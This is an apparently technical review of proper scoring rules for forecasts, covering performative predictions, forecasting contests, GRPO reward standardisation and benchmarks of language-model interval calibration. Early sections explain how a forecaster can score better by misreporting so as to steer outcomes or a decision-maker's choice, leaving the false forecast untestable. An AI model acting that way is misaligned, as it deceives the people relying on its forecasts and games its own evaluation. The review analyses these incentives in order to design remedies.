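A published forecast can affect what it predicts even if the forecaster does nothing else. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy explicitly assumed no such effect in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, but that most later work has left this assumption unstated.

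In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once they have made it. They prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a dishonest forecast can have a better expected score even when exactly one honest forecast exists. If the forecast's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and at random, an honest forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never the best one.

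This happens because a small misreport barely worsens the expected score directly, but can have a much larger effect by changing how predictable the outcome is. Suppose a company publishes a 90% interval for its quarterly sales, and its managers speed up or delay orders so that sales land inside it. They try harder when the interval is narrower, so the standard deviation of sales is 5 plus 0.3 times the interval's half-width.

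| Published interval around the mean | Standard deviation of sales | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±16.2 (honest) | 9.9 | 90% | 40.7 |
| ±10.1 (best expected score) | 8.0 | 79% | 36.2 |

The forecaster scores best with an interval that claims 90% coverage but actually has 79%. Misreporting makes sales more predictable, which improves the score by more than the extra misses worsen it.

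Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the Brier score with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The best-scoring forecasts differed from the true probabilities by an average straight-line distance of 0.10. For events with two outcomes, they construct proper rules that make this error as small as desired, but the penalty for a given misreport must be enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. They also prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small with three outcomes. These results concern reports of whole distributions, but they make a general fix for forecasts of quantities seem unlikely.

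There may also be several honest forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. Even a forecaster limited to honest predictions would therefore avoid 60%, and it would have no scoring reason to prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% chance.

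Forecasting what would happen under each possible decision removes some of these problems, but gives the forecaster an incentive to influence the decision. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which an event has a 50% chance under option A and a 25% chance under option B, and a decision maker picks the option with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to A, where the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who states 20% for A instead gets B chosen and expects a score of 0.19, and nobody can test the false forecast because A was not chosen. For 90% intervals and normally distributed beliefs, steering the decision towards a more predictable option improves the expected Winkler score by 4.13 times the difference between the two options' standard deviations.

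Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores cannot solve this problem in general. They propose subtracting an estimate of the best attainable score, so that the forecaster gains nothing when outcomes are easier to predict. The estimate requires several outcomes under the same conditions, though two are enough for some scores of whole distributions. But for the interval score, the amount to subtract is the gap between the averages of the highest and lowest 5% of outcomes, and no fixed number of outcomes gives an unbiased estimate of this gap for every distribution.

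Another remedy is to make two or more predictors compete in a zero-sum game, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes. If each predictor is rewarded for its score relative to the others' scores, none gains from an outcome that is easier for all of them to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing how the forecaster learns. A training procedure can hold the distribution of outcomes fixed while it improves the forecast, then observe the new outcomes and repeat. If the forecasts converge, the final one is honest, but the starting point determines which honest forecast it is. Training on past events similarly prevents a model from improving its score by influencing outcomes, because its answers cannot change a recorded outcome. This is a reason to prefer resolved questions for training, although it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave once people act on its forecasts.

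### Contests

A forecaster who wants to beat a rival should maximise the probability of having the better score rather than minimise the expected score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two competing forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports a number above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 80%. Real contestants have used similar strategies. The winner of a 2017 contest to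 predict American college basketball games told the organiser, Kaggle, that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

The incentive can be stronger with intervals. Suppose two forecasters both have a standard normal belief. One states the honest 90% interval, from −1.645 to 1.645, and the other raises only the lower bound, to −1.6. The second interval is slightly narrower, so the second forecaster wins unless the outcome falls below about −1.6, and has a 94.5% chance of winning. The expected score is worse by only 0.002. If the contest adds up scores over ten independent questions, the second forecaster wins about 58% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster wins about 63% of the time.

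More questions therefore help in this example, but they don't always restore honesty. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which one forecaster knows the probability of every event and the others know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster can improve their chance of winning by moving their forecasts towards 50%. If the true probabilities are 90% and there are at least 32 events, reporting 70% throughout gives them a better chance of winning than staying close to the truth. It worsens their expected score, but it also makes their total score less variable, so they are less likely to lose their lead. A weaker forecaster has the opposite incentive, because taking a risk gives them their best chance of catching up. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be approximately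 honest if each thinks they could win and is sufficiently unsure about the other's report.

Leaderboards for AI models create similar incentives for the developers who submit models. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question with a numerical answer on which many experts make similar predictions, but the outcome is likely to be far from all of them. An honest expert among n wins about one time in n, but can win almost half the time by moving just outside the group on one side.

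Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can always make honesty the only best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Srinivasan and colleagues think organisers are reluctant to let chance decide. They instead compare each expert with a combination of the other experts' best predictions, which is less noisy than the outcome. Their method is designed for point predictions, and they don't fully analyse its incentives.

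The prize causes these problems, not the average score. If an evaluator publishes average scores but doesn't pay or promote anyone for finishing first, the original incentive is unchanged.

### Forecasters who dislike large losses

A risk-averse forecaster gives extra weight to very bad scores, which under the interval score come from large misses. Such a forecaster will accept a larger width penalty to reduce the penalty for misses. The best interval is therefore too wide, with less than the intended 5% probability of an outcome above the upper bound.

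For example, suppose the forecaster minimises the average of the squared score, so that a score of 20 is four times as bad as a score of 10. If their belief is a standard normal distribution, their best "90%" interval is ±2.07 instead of ±1.645. It has 96% coverage, and its expected unsquared score is 7% above the minimum. An evaluator who sees only the intervals can't tell whether this forecaster is risk-averse or underconfident.

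*Efficient Interval Scoring Rules* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2009) gives an earlier version of their rule for people. This version pays nothing for an interval wider than γ times the range of possible outcomes, even if the interval contains the outcome. Here γ is again the minimum confidence level. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 20 weeks, nobody gains by stating an interval wider than 18 weeks, however risk-averse they are.

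An organiser can also pay with chances to win a fixed prize. Any forecaster who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. This requires a bounded score, such as the interval score on the x/(x + 100) scale, where a 90% interval never scores worse than 20. A forecaster who scores S could then win with probability 1 − S/20. Schlag and van der Weele note that experimenters have doubts about how well such lotteries work with real people.

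### What a language model believes

A person's interval is honest if its endpoints are quantiles of the person's belief. It is less clear what counts as a language model's belief. Its belief could be the spread of its answers to the same question asked many times, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or some quantity in its internal activations. Any of these can differ from the interval the model states.

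Epstein and colleagues compared the intervals that GPT-4o-mini stated with sets of answers built from its probabilities for the first token of the answer. At the 90% level, the stated intervals contained the truth 63% of the time and the token-based sets 85% of the time. At 99%, the figures were 64% and 90%. The token-based sets still had a worse interval score at the 90% level, 33.3 against 27.9, and did better only at higher levels, even though their coverage might suggest that the token probabilities are the model's real belief. They may have scored worse partly because Epstein and colleagues built each set from the most likely answers, while the score favours central intervals.

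Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only a random slice of its full distribution each time, and answers as if that slice were the whole. This would explain why coverage barely rises when they ask for more confidence. If the hypothesis is right, asking many times and taking the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds would recover the full 90% interval. They present the hypothesis as an assumption, and other explanations could also account for the flat coverage.

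Disagreement between samples can worsen a model's average interval score. For any outcome, the interval with the average endpoints scores at least as well as the separate intervals do on average, because the pinball loss is convex. In the silver example, where the outcome was 117.6, a model that answers "120 to 150" once and "100 to 130" once scores 78 and 30, for an average of 54. The averaged interval, "110 to 140", scores 30. Unless the samples draw on different evidence, a model that minimised its expected score would give the same interval every time, or intervals with equal expected scores.

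A model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily reflect how much its samples disagree. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, the share of samples that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%.

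Sarfati and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether its answer would be right. The calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, but the two separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. For this model, the probe may only have learned a better scale for information that the stated confidence already contained.

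The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the probe gives the right one higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. The probe still did better after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning text revealed the answer or the probability. So the activations contained information about the model's accuracy that was missing from its stated confidence. But Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on known outcomes, so this does not show that the model uses that information or could report it.

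A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its belief either. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article from the prompt, the forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A larger model in the same family stated almost the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first. All these experiments concern confidence in a single answer, so they are only indirect evidence about the intervals a model states.

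The interval score can also reward a model for departing from its internal estimate. Suppose that estimate is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 around the same mean. A 90% interval based on the internal estimate, ±1.645 around the mean, has 59% coverage and an expected score of 12.5. If training teaches the model to double the width, coverage rises to 90% and the expected score improves to 8.3 (lower is better). The wider interval is more useful to anyone who relies on it, even if it doesn't sincerely report what the model believes. A good average score is therefore evidence that a model's endpoints work as quantiles on similar questions, but it can't show that they match the model's internal estimate.

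## Experiments that train models on proper scores

A proper score determines which report is best, but training may not lead a model to that report. Training adjusts the model in small steps using a limited number of outcomes, and some algorithms rescale the score before using it. The effects of limited data can be seen in ordinary neural networks. For language models, nearly all the evidence comes from related scores such as the Brier score and the CRPS.

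### Ordinary networks and limited data

A network that forecasts intervals takes a description of a case and outputs the interval's lower and upper endpoints, l and u. Training computes the interval score for a case with a known outcome, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower it. For a 90% interval, an outcome inside the interval pulls both endpoints inwards with a strength of 1. An outcome beyond one endpoint pushes that endpoint outwards with a strength of 19 and pulls the other inwards with a strength of 1. Over many cases, these effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie beyond each endpoint.

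An interval fitted to only a few cases can cover a smaller share of new outcomes than of training outcomes. Suppose a model sees 10 outcomes from one continuous distribution and chooses the interval with the best average score on them. That interval runs from the smallest outcome to the largest. The 10 outcomes divide the number line into 11 gaps, and a new outcome is equally likely to fall in any of them. Nine of the gaps lie inside the interval, so its expected coverage of new outcomes is 9/11, or about 82%.

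| Training outcomes | Coverage on the training outcomes | Expected coverage on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 82% |
| 30 | 93% | 87% |
| 90 | 91% | 89% |

A large dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a flexible model can divide the data into small groups. If the model learns a separate interval for each of 100 categories and has 10 outcomes in each, its expected coverage is still 82%, despite the 1,000 outcomes. In the extreme case, a network memorises the outcome of every training case and gives it as an interval of zero width. Its training score is a perfect 0, but its intervals for new cases will almost always miss.

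Chung and colleagues made an early case against relying on this kind of loss in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2021). They argued that pinball loss can produce poor quantiles and doesn't let the designer control the balance between calibration and sharpness, and they proposed other training objectives that do.

A common remedy is to keep some outcomes out of training and use them afterward to adjust the intervals until coverage is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this for a reward model, a network that predicts how good a language model's answer is. The reward model learns several quantiles with pinball loss, and a separate calibration step turns them into an interval for each answer. Answers with wide intervals then have less influence on the language model's training. This adjustment can correct the average width, but the held-out data must resemble the questions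 the model will face later.

Pinball loss can also be applied to a language model by adding a small network that outputs quantiles instead of text. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried this on two tasks in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. The quantile version's predictions of code running time had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.60 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on squared errors. Its predictions of a molecular property had a typical error of 0.920, compared with 0.822 for the reinforcement learning model. These figures measure the accuracy of single predictions, not whether the quantiles were calibrated.

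### How GRPO uses a score

A language model usually writes its forecast as text, and a score can't be differentiated through randomly sampled words. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling several answers and making those with higher rewards more likely. If lower scores are better, the reward is the negative of the score.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a popular algorithm for this. It processes each question in five steps:

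1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. A program scores every answer against the same known outcome.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so better-than-average answers have positive values.
4. It divides these values by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
5. It makes the text of answers with positive values more likely and the text of answers with negative values less likely.

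The third step, subtracting the average, is harmless because it doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Ye and colleagues prove in *ALPHABET* that, for a group of G answers, it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which is 15/16 for a group of 16.

The fourth step, reward standardisation, removes information about the size of the differences between scores. Suppose three intervals all contain the outcome and score 30, 40 and 50. Their standardised rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Three intervals that all miss and score 400, 600 and 800 get the same standardised rewards. The differences between scores are 20 times as large in the second group, but the model learns equally strongly from both.

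This may do little harm in mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong and the correct answer is always the same. In forecasting, though, the same situation can have several outcomes, and the best report depends on weighing them correctly. A proper score weighs them by making some outcomes count more than others for a given change in the report.

### Standardisation makes probability forecasts overconfident

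In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on yes-or-no outcomes with the logarithmic score as the reward. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes". A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from real gene experiments. The model had to predict whether disabling one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

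They compared GRPO with a version that skips the division and with two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group, and PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. The calibration errors in the table are average gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
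|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without standardisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, ordinary GRPO training led to forecasts of 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%. The accuracy figures don't show this because they depend only on which side of 50% each forecast falls.

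To see why this happens, suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's sampled forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that is higher by a small amount d gains about d/0.7 if the event happens and loses about d/0.3 if it doesn't. The event happens 70% of the time, so the expected gain and loss cancel and the forecast stays where it is.

Standardisation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the upward and downward pushes are equally strong. The upward push occurs 70% of the time and the downward push 30%, so the forecast rises. It keeps rising at 80% and 90%, and stops only at the highest value available. The same argument applies to the Brier score.

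Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a feedback loop. When the model's forecasts were spread evenly over all probabilities, standardised GRPO estimated the benefit of each forecast almost correctly. Once the forecasts clustered around the true probability, it overestimated the benefit of more extreme forecasts, and this bias grew as the model became more overconfident. They also found that the limit PPO and GRPO place on how much an answer's probability can change in one update caused no systematic error. This limit differs from a cap on the reward, which can make a proper score improper.

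### A tilted target for several outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the correct probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found. Let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's sampled forecasts would earn if k occurred. In the limit of large groups, standardised GRPO updates the model as if the correct probabilities were proportional to

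```
q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)
```

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Outcomes under which the sampled forecasts have very different scores therefore count for less. For example, suppose the correct probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Ignoring ε, training would push the forecasts towards 75%, 19% and 6%.

The target stays correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. If the likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as in this example, the forecasts become too confident. Other patterns can flatten the forecasts or move probability between outcomes. The target also changes as the model changes. In the earlier yes-or-no example with a true probability of 70%, the target starts at about 84% and rises to about 93% once the forecasts reach 84%.

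The proof assumes that every answer in a group is based on the same evidence. But in the actual training, the model searched for news separately for each answer, so Ye and colleagues also tested the effect by experiment. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, under two rewards, each with and without standardisation. The table gives results after 39 training steps on 3,188 forecasts, with unusable answers counted as the worst possible forecast.

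| Reward | Standardisation | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with standardisation made its probabilities worse. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, slightly better than the model trained with standardisation and the logarithmic reward. Unusable answers explain part of the difference for the Brier reward, but a large difference remained when Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both versions gave usable forecasts. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was correct. Standardisation mainly harmed calibration, and the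 forecasts were too confident, as in the simpler experiments.

The successful runs show that training on a proper score can teach a language model to report better probabilities. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, better reporting improved scores more than better searching did. When they gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Switching from the untrained model's articles to the trained model's improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02.

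### Learning from one outcome per question

Even without standardisation, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a team with a 70% chance of winning loses, a lower forecast would have scored better, even though 70% was correct. Such errors average out over many questions, but a model may learn accidental patterns before they do.

Researchers have tried to get more training signal from the available outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 past true-or-false questions, of which 90,000 were synthetic. Its best system combined seven training runs and had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The system scored significantly better than much larger frontier models of the time. Ye and colleagues asked for forecasts of the same event on several dates before it was decided. This turned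 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks and gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 with only one date per event. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games, using the betting market for comparison. Rewarding the model according to who won each game failed. They attribute this to noise in the outcomes and to the effect of training on the model's written reasoning. When an answer does well by luck, training makes all of its reasoning more likely, including parts unrelated to the result.

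They fixed both problems. They based the reward on the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation, instead of on one game's result. They also kept the reward from changing the reasoning text, either by having the model answer directly or by updating only the forecast. The model that answered directly matched the betting market's calibration.

This doesn't contradict the gains that Ye and colleagues found with single outcomes, since they measured improvement over an untrained model and did not require calibration as good as a market's. The football solution also needs many comparable situations. A designer could score an interval for a hospital's daily admissions against all the outcomes from similar past days and average the results, but a one-off quantity such as the 2025 silver deficit has no obvious set of comparable outcomes.

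### Rewards for numerical forecasts

Park and colleagues trained language models on a reward based on the CRPS. Each sampled answer is a single number, and the whole group of answers serves as the predictive distribution. For K predictions p₁ to p_K and an outcome y, the reward for the group is

```
− (average distance between a prediction and y)
+ ½ × (average distance between two predictions)
```

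where the second average runs over all K² ordered pairs, including each prediction paired with itself. The first term rewards predictions close to the outcome. The second offsets the incentive to give the same number every time. Each answer then receives the amount by which it improves the group's reward.

Suppose the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, and the outcome is 5. A squared-error reward would rank 8 last because it is furthest from the outcome. But without 8, all the predictions would be below the outcome. Under the CRPS-based reward, 4 and 8 each receive about 0.36, and 3 receives only 0.11 because it adds little to what 4 already provides.

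Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time or memory use of code and three properties of molecules. Across the five datasets, the coverage of its 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with the CRPS-based reward, 15 with ordinary supervised training and 42 with a squared-error reward. The squared-error result fits the theory, since squared error rewards a model for giving the mean every time. The CRPS-based reward also made the averaged predictions more accurate.

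But Park and colleagues rescaled the spread of every method's predictions after training and before measuring coverage. The comparison therefore shows that the CRPS-based reward produced a more useful spread, but not that it produced the right width without rescaling. There is also reason to expect intervals that are too narrow, because Park and colleagues note that a finite group of K predictions understates the average distance between predictions by a factor of (K − 1)/K. They also note that the reward for a finite group need not be proper.

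The effect can be calculated if the model's belief and predictions are both normally distributed. With the 12 predictions per question that Park and colleagues used in training, the standard deviation that maximizes the group reward is 15% too small, so a 90% interval based on it would have 84% coverage. With 48 predictions, coverage would be 89%. Leaving out the pairs that match a prediction with itself would remove this bias.

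Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, found that adding a CRPS term to the training reward doesn't always improve calibration. They trained the language model GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a program for a graphics chip would run than a reference program. The model divided its probability among eight ranges of speed. Its calibration error was 0.441 before training. Training that rewarded only a correct choice of range reduced the error by 0.031. With a Brier term added to that reward, the reduction was 0.106, but with a CRPS term added instead, it was 0.025.

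The size of the terms may explain part of this. Khan and colleagues divided the CRPS by seven, so a model that was completely confident in a range next to the correct one lost 1/7 of a point, compared with a full point under their Brier term. Their calibration measure also uses only the probability of the most likely range, while the CRPS gives partial credit for being close. After training with the Brier term, the calibration error was still about 0.34. The average error in the predicted speed rose under all three rewards.

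Under the CRPS-based reward of Park and colleagues, the spread of a model's samples expresses its uncertainty, so the samples should differ. When a model is trained on the interval score, each sample is an interval that already expresses uncertainty, so an ideal model would give the same interval every time.

### The interval score as a reward

In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko proposed using the average log interval score as a reward for language models, arguing that it is suitable because it is proper. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with either this score or the plain interval score.

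The closest case is TabCon, the system for tabular data in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* The weighted interval score is one of six components of its reward. Other components directly reward short intervals and accurate coverage, so TabCon's good coverage can't be credited to the interval score.

The overconfidence that standardisation causes in probability forecasts should also affect intervals. We can estimate how strongly under some simplifying assumptions:

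- The groups are large, and the model's sampled intervals for a question differ only slightly, so an outcome lies inside all of them or outside all of them.
- The two endpoints vary independently of each other and by the same amount, with standard deviation s.

If the outcome lies inside a 90% interval, the rewards in the group differ only because the interval widths differ, and their standard deviation is √2 × s. If the outcome lies beyond one endpoint, moving that endpoint changes the reward 19 times as much as moving the other one by the same amount, and the standard deviation is √(19² + 1²) × s, or about 19.03 × s. GRPO divides by these standard deviations, which changes how strongly training moves each endpoint.

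| Position of the outcome | Direction of the pull on an endpoint | Strength under the plain score | Strength after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the interval | Inwards | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
| Beyond this endpoint | Outwards | 19 | 19/19.03 = 1.00 |
| Beyond the other endpoint | Inwards | 1 | 1/19.03 = 0.05 |

The strengths after standardisation are in units of 1/s. Let p be the probability of an outcome beyond each endpoint. Training stops moving the endpoints when the inward and outward pulls balance:

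```
plain score:      1 × (1 − 2p)    + 1 × p    = 19 × p      so p = 5%
standardised:     0.71 × (1 − 2p) + 0.05 × p = 1.00 × p    so p = 30%
```

With standardisation, the model's "90%" intervals therefore cover about 40% of outcomes, compared with 90% without it. For a standard normal belief, the standardised interval is about ±0.53 instead of ±1.645, and its expected score is 8.65 instead of 4.13. The shape of the belief doesn't affect the coverage in this calculation. The log interval score gives the same result if the logarithms of the endpoints meet the assumptions.

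The same calculation works for other requested levels.

| Requested coverage | Coverage after standardisation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 41% |
| 99% | 41% |

The requested confidence level affects the score only through the penalty for misses, which is larger at higher levels. Standardisation removes most of that difference, so a model trained this way would give nearly the same interval whether the requested level was 80% or 99%.

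Real samples will not match the assumptions exactly. An answer with a higher best guess will tend to have both endpoints higher, and a correlation of 0.5 between the endpoints lowers the balance point to 32% coverage. If the answers share a centre and differ only in width, the balance point rises to 50%. If the upper endpoint varies twice as much as the lower one, coverage is 41%, but about 20% of outcomes fall below the interval and 39% above it. The calculation does not apply when the answers vary so much that the same outcome lies inside some intervals and outside others. The exact 40% figure is therefore uncertain, but the direction of the error agrees with the experiments on probabilities.

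Training runs with and without standardisation could test this prediction. Each run should include several requested coverage levels and measure coverage on questions the model has not seen. If the calculation is roughly right, the coverage of the model trained with standardisation will be far too low and will barely change with the requested level.

Leaving out the division is the simplest remedy, but then questions with large units or large misses dominate training. Taking logarithms or dividing by a scale fixed in advance solves the problem of units. To also keep the overall size of updates steady, a designer could divide by one standard deviation computed over a large batch of different questions. A single outcome would barely affect that divisor, so hits and misses would keep nearly their correct relative sizes. Limits on the size of each update need similar care, because with small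 batches they could mostly shrink the updates that contain large misses.

Unusable answers are another practical problem. In the *ALPHABET* experiments, an answer without a valid forecast received the worst possible Brier score, but the interval score has no worst value. A fixed score for unusable answers would reward giving them on hard questions, just as a fixed score for skipped questions rewards skipping hard ones. A bounded version of the score, such as the one that transforms values to x/(x + 100), avoids this because the designer can give unusable answers a score at least as bad as that of any valid interval.

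A language model trained on the interval score would also need to be compared with specialised models for numerical series. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that these are strong competitors and far smaller than the leading language models. On standard numerical benchmarks, removing the language model from a forecasting system can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Questions such as the one about silver, where some of the relevant evidence is in news reports, would better test what a language model adds.

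## Language models measured with the interval score

Several groups have used the interval score, or coverage, to grade intervals stated by existing language models. These models were trained on other objectives, and the prompts in the two main benchmarks don't mention the score. Intervals that are too narrow also worsen the expected score. Low coverage in these tests therefore suggests overconfidence or poor knowledge rather than attempts to game the score.

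### Orders of magnitude

Epstein and colleagues built their benchmark, FermiEval, from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each reference answer is a power of ten, and the model states its interval as two whole-number exponents. They used 500 questions for tuning and another 500 for testing. The table below covers GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a fast version of Grok 4, all small models that newer ones have since replaced. Scores are averages over the three models, and one unit of width is one power of ten.

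| Requested level | Penalty per unit of miss | Score as stated | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| 95% | 40 | 59.5 | 43.0 |
| 99% | 200 | 292.7 | 118.8 |

The scores in the third column rise almost exactly in proportion to the penalty. Dividing each score by its penalty gives 1.46, 1.49 and 1.46. Misses make up most of these scores, so the average distance by which intervals missed hardly changed when the models had to be more confident. Coverage hardly changed either. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63%, 59% and 64% at the three confidence levels.

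The misses were also large. GPT-4o-mini had 63% coverage and a score of 27.9 at the 90% level, so its misses must have averaged more than three powers of ten, unless its intervals averaged more than five powers of ten wide. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.9 square centimetres, so covering the state would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies, but the benchmark's answer is 10¹³. A model that gave the interval "14 to 15", in powers of ten, would have been right, but at the 99% level it would have received a penalty of 200.

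Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to adjust new intervals. It has four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals for a set of calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each question, record how far the answer lies outside the interval. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer endpoint as a negative number.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 500 calibration questions and a 90% target, this is the 451st.
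4. Lower every new lower bound and raise every new upper bound by that number.

If a new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions, its number is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. It therefore has at least a 451/501, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 451st. After the correction, coverage was close to the requested level for all the models. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, and it fails if the new questions are of a different kind.

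The correction moves every endpoint by the same amount, so it adds no knowledge about any particular question, and the improvement in the score must come from better calibration. The score improved by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level.) A better correction might improve the score further, so these percentages are a lower limit on how much of the score was due to miscalibration.

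Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model draws on only a random slice of its distribution each time, which they call a perception tunnel. If the slice always holds a share β of the probability, this hypothesis predicts a value of β(1 − α) for the flat coverage. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's figures given sampling errors of about two percentage points.

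A model that ignored the requested confidence level would fit those figures about as well. Asking a model the same question repeatedly could help tell the two explanations apart. Under the hypothesis with β = 0.65, the lower bound of a 90% interval could fall anywhere from the 3rd to the 38th percentile of the model's full distribution on each attempt. If a model gives nearly the same interval every time, the hypothesis is wrong for that model.

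### Quantities in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko took their 1,000 questions from news articles about outcomes that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested 11 models on the questions alone, the questions with some background, and the questions with a tool for searching about 320,000 earlier news articles.

With the search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals had the best coverage, at 79.1%. Coverage was 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the shortfall from 90%.

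The log interval score ranks the models differently than coverage does. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than Claude Opus 4.6, 75.3% against 73.6%, but a worse score, 7.32 against 7.00. GPT-5.1 also scored better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on both measures, and Qin and Andriushchenko describe its intervals as wide but still often wrong.

The two measures differ most clearly in the test of reasoning effort, where the models had background information but no search tool. Each table cell gives coverage, then the log interval score.

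| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 7.43 | 78.4%, 6.97 | 76.0%, 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 7.45 | 69.7%, 7.05 | 72.6%, 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 8.35 | 71.4%, 8.12 | 72.7%, 7.80 |
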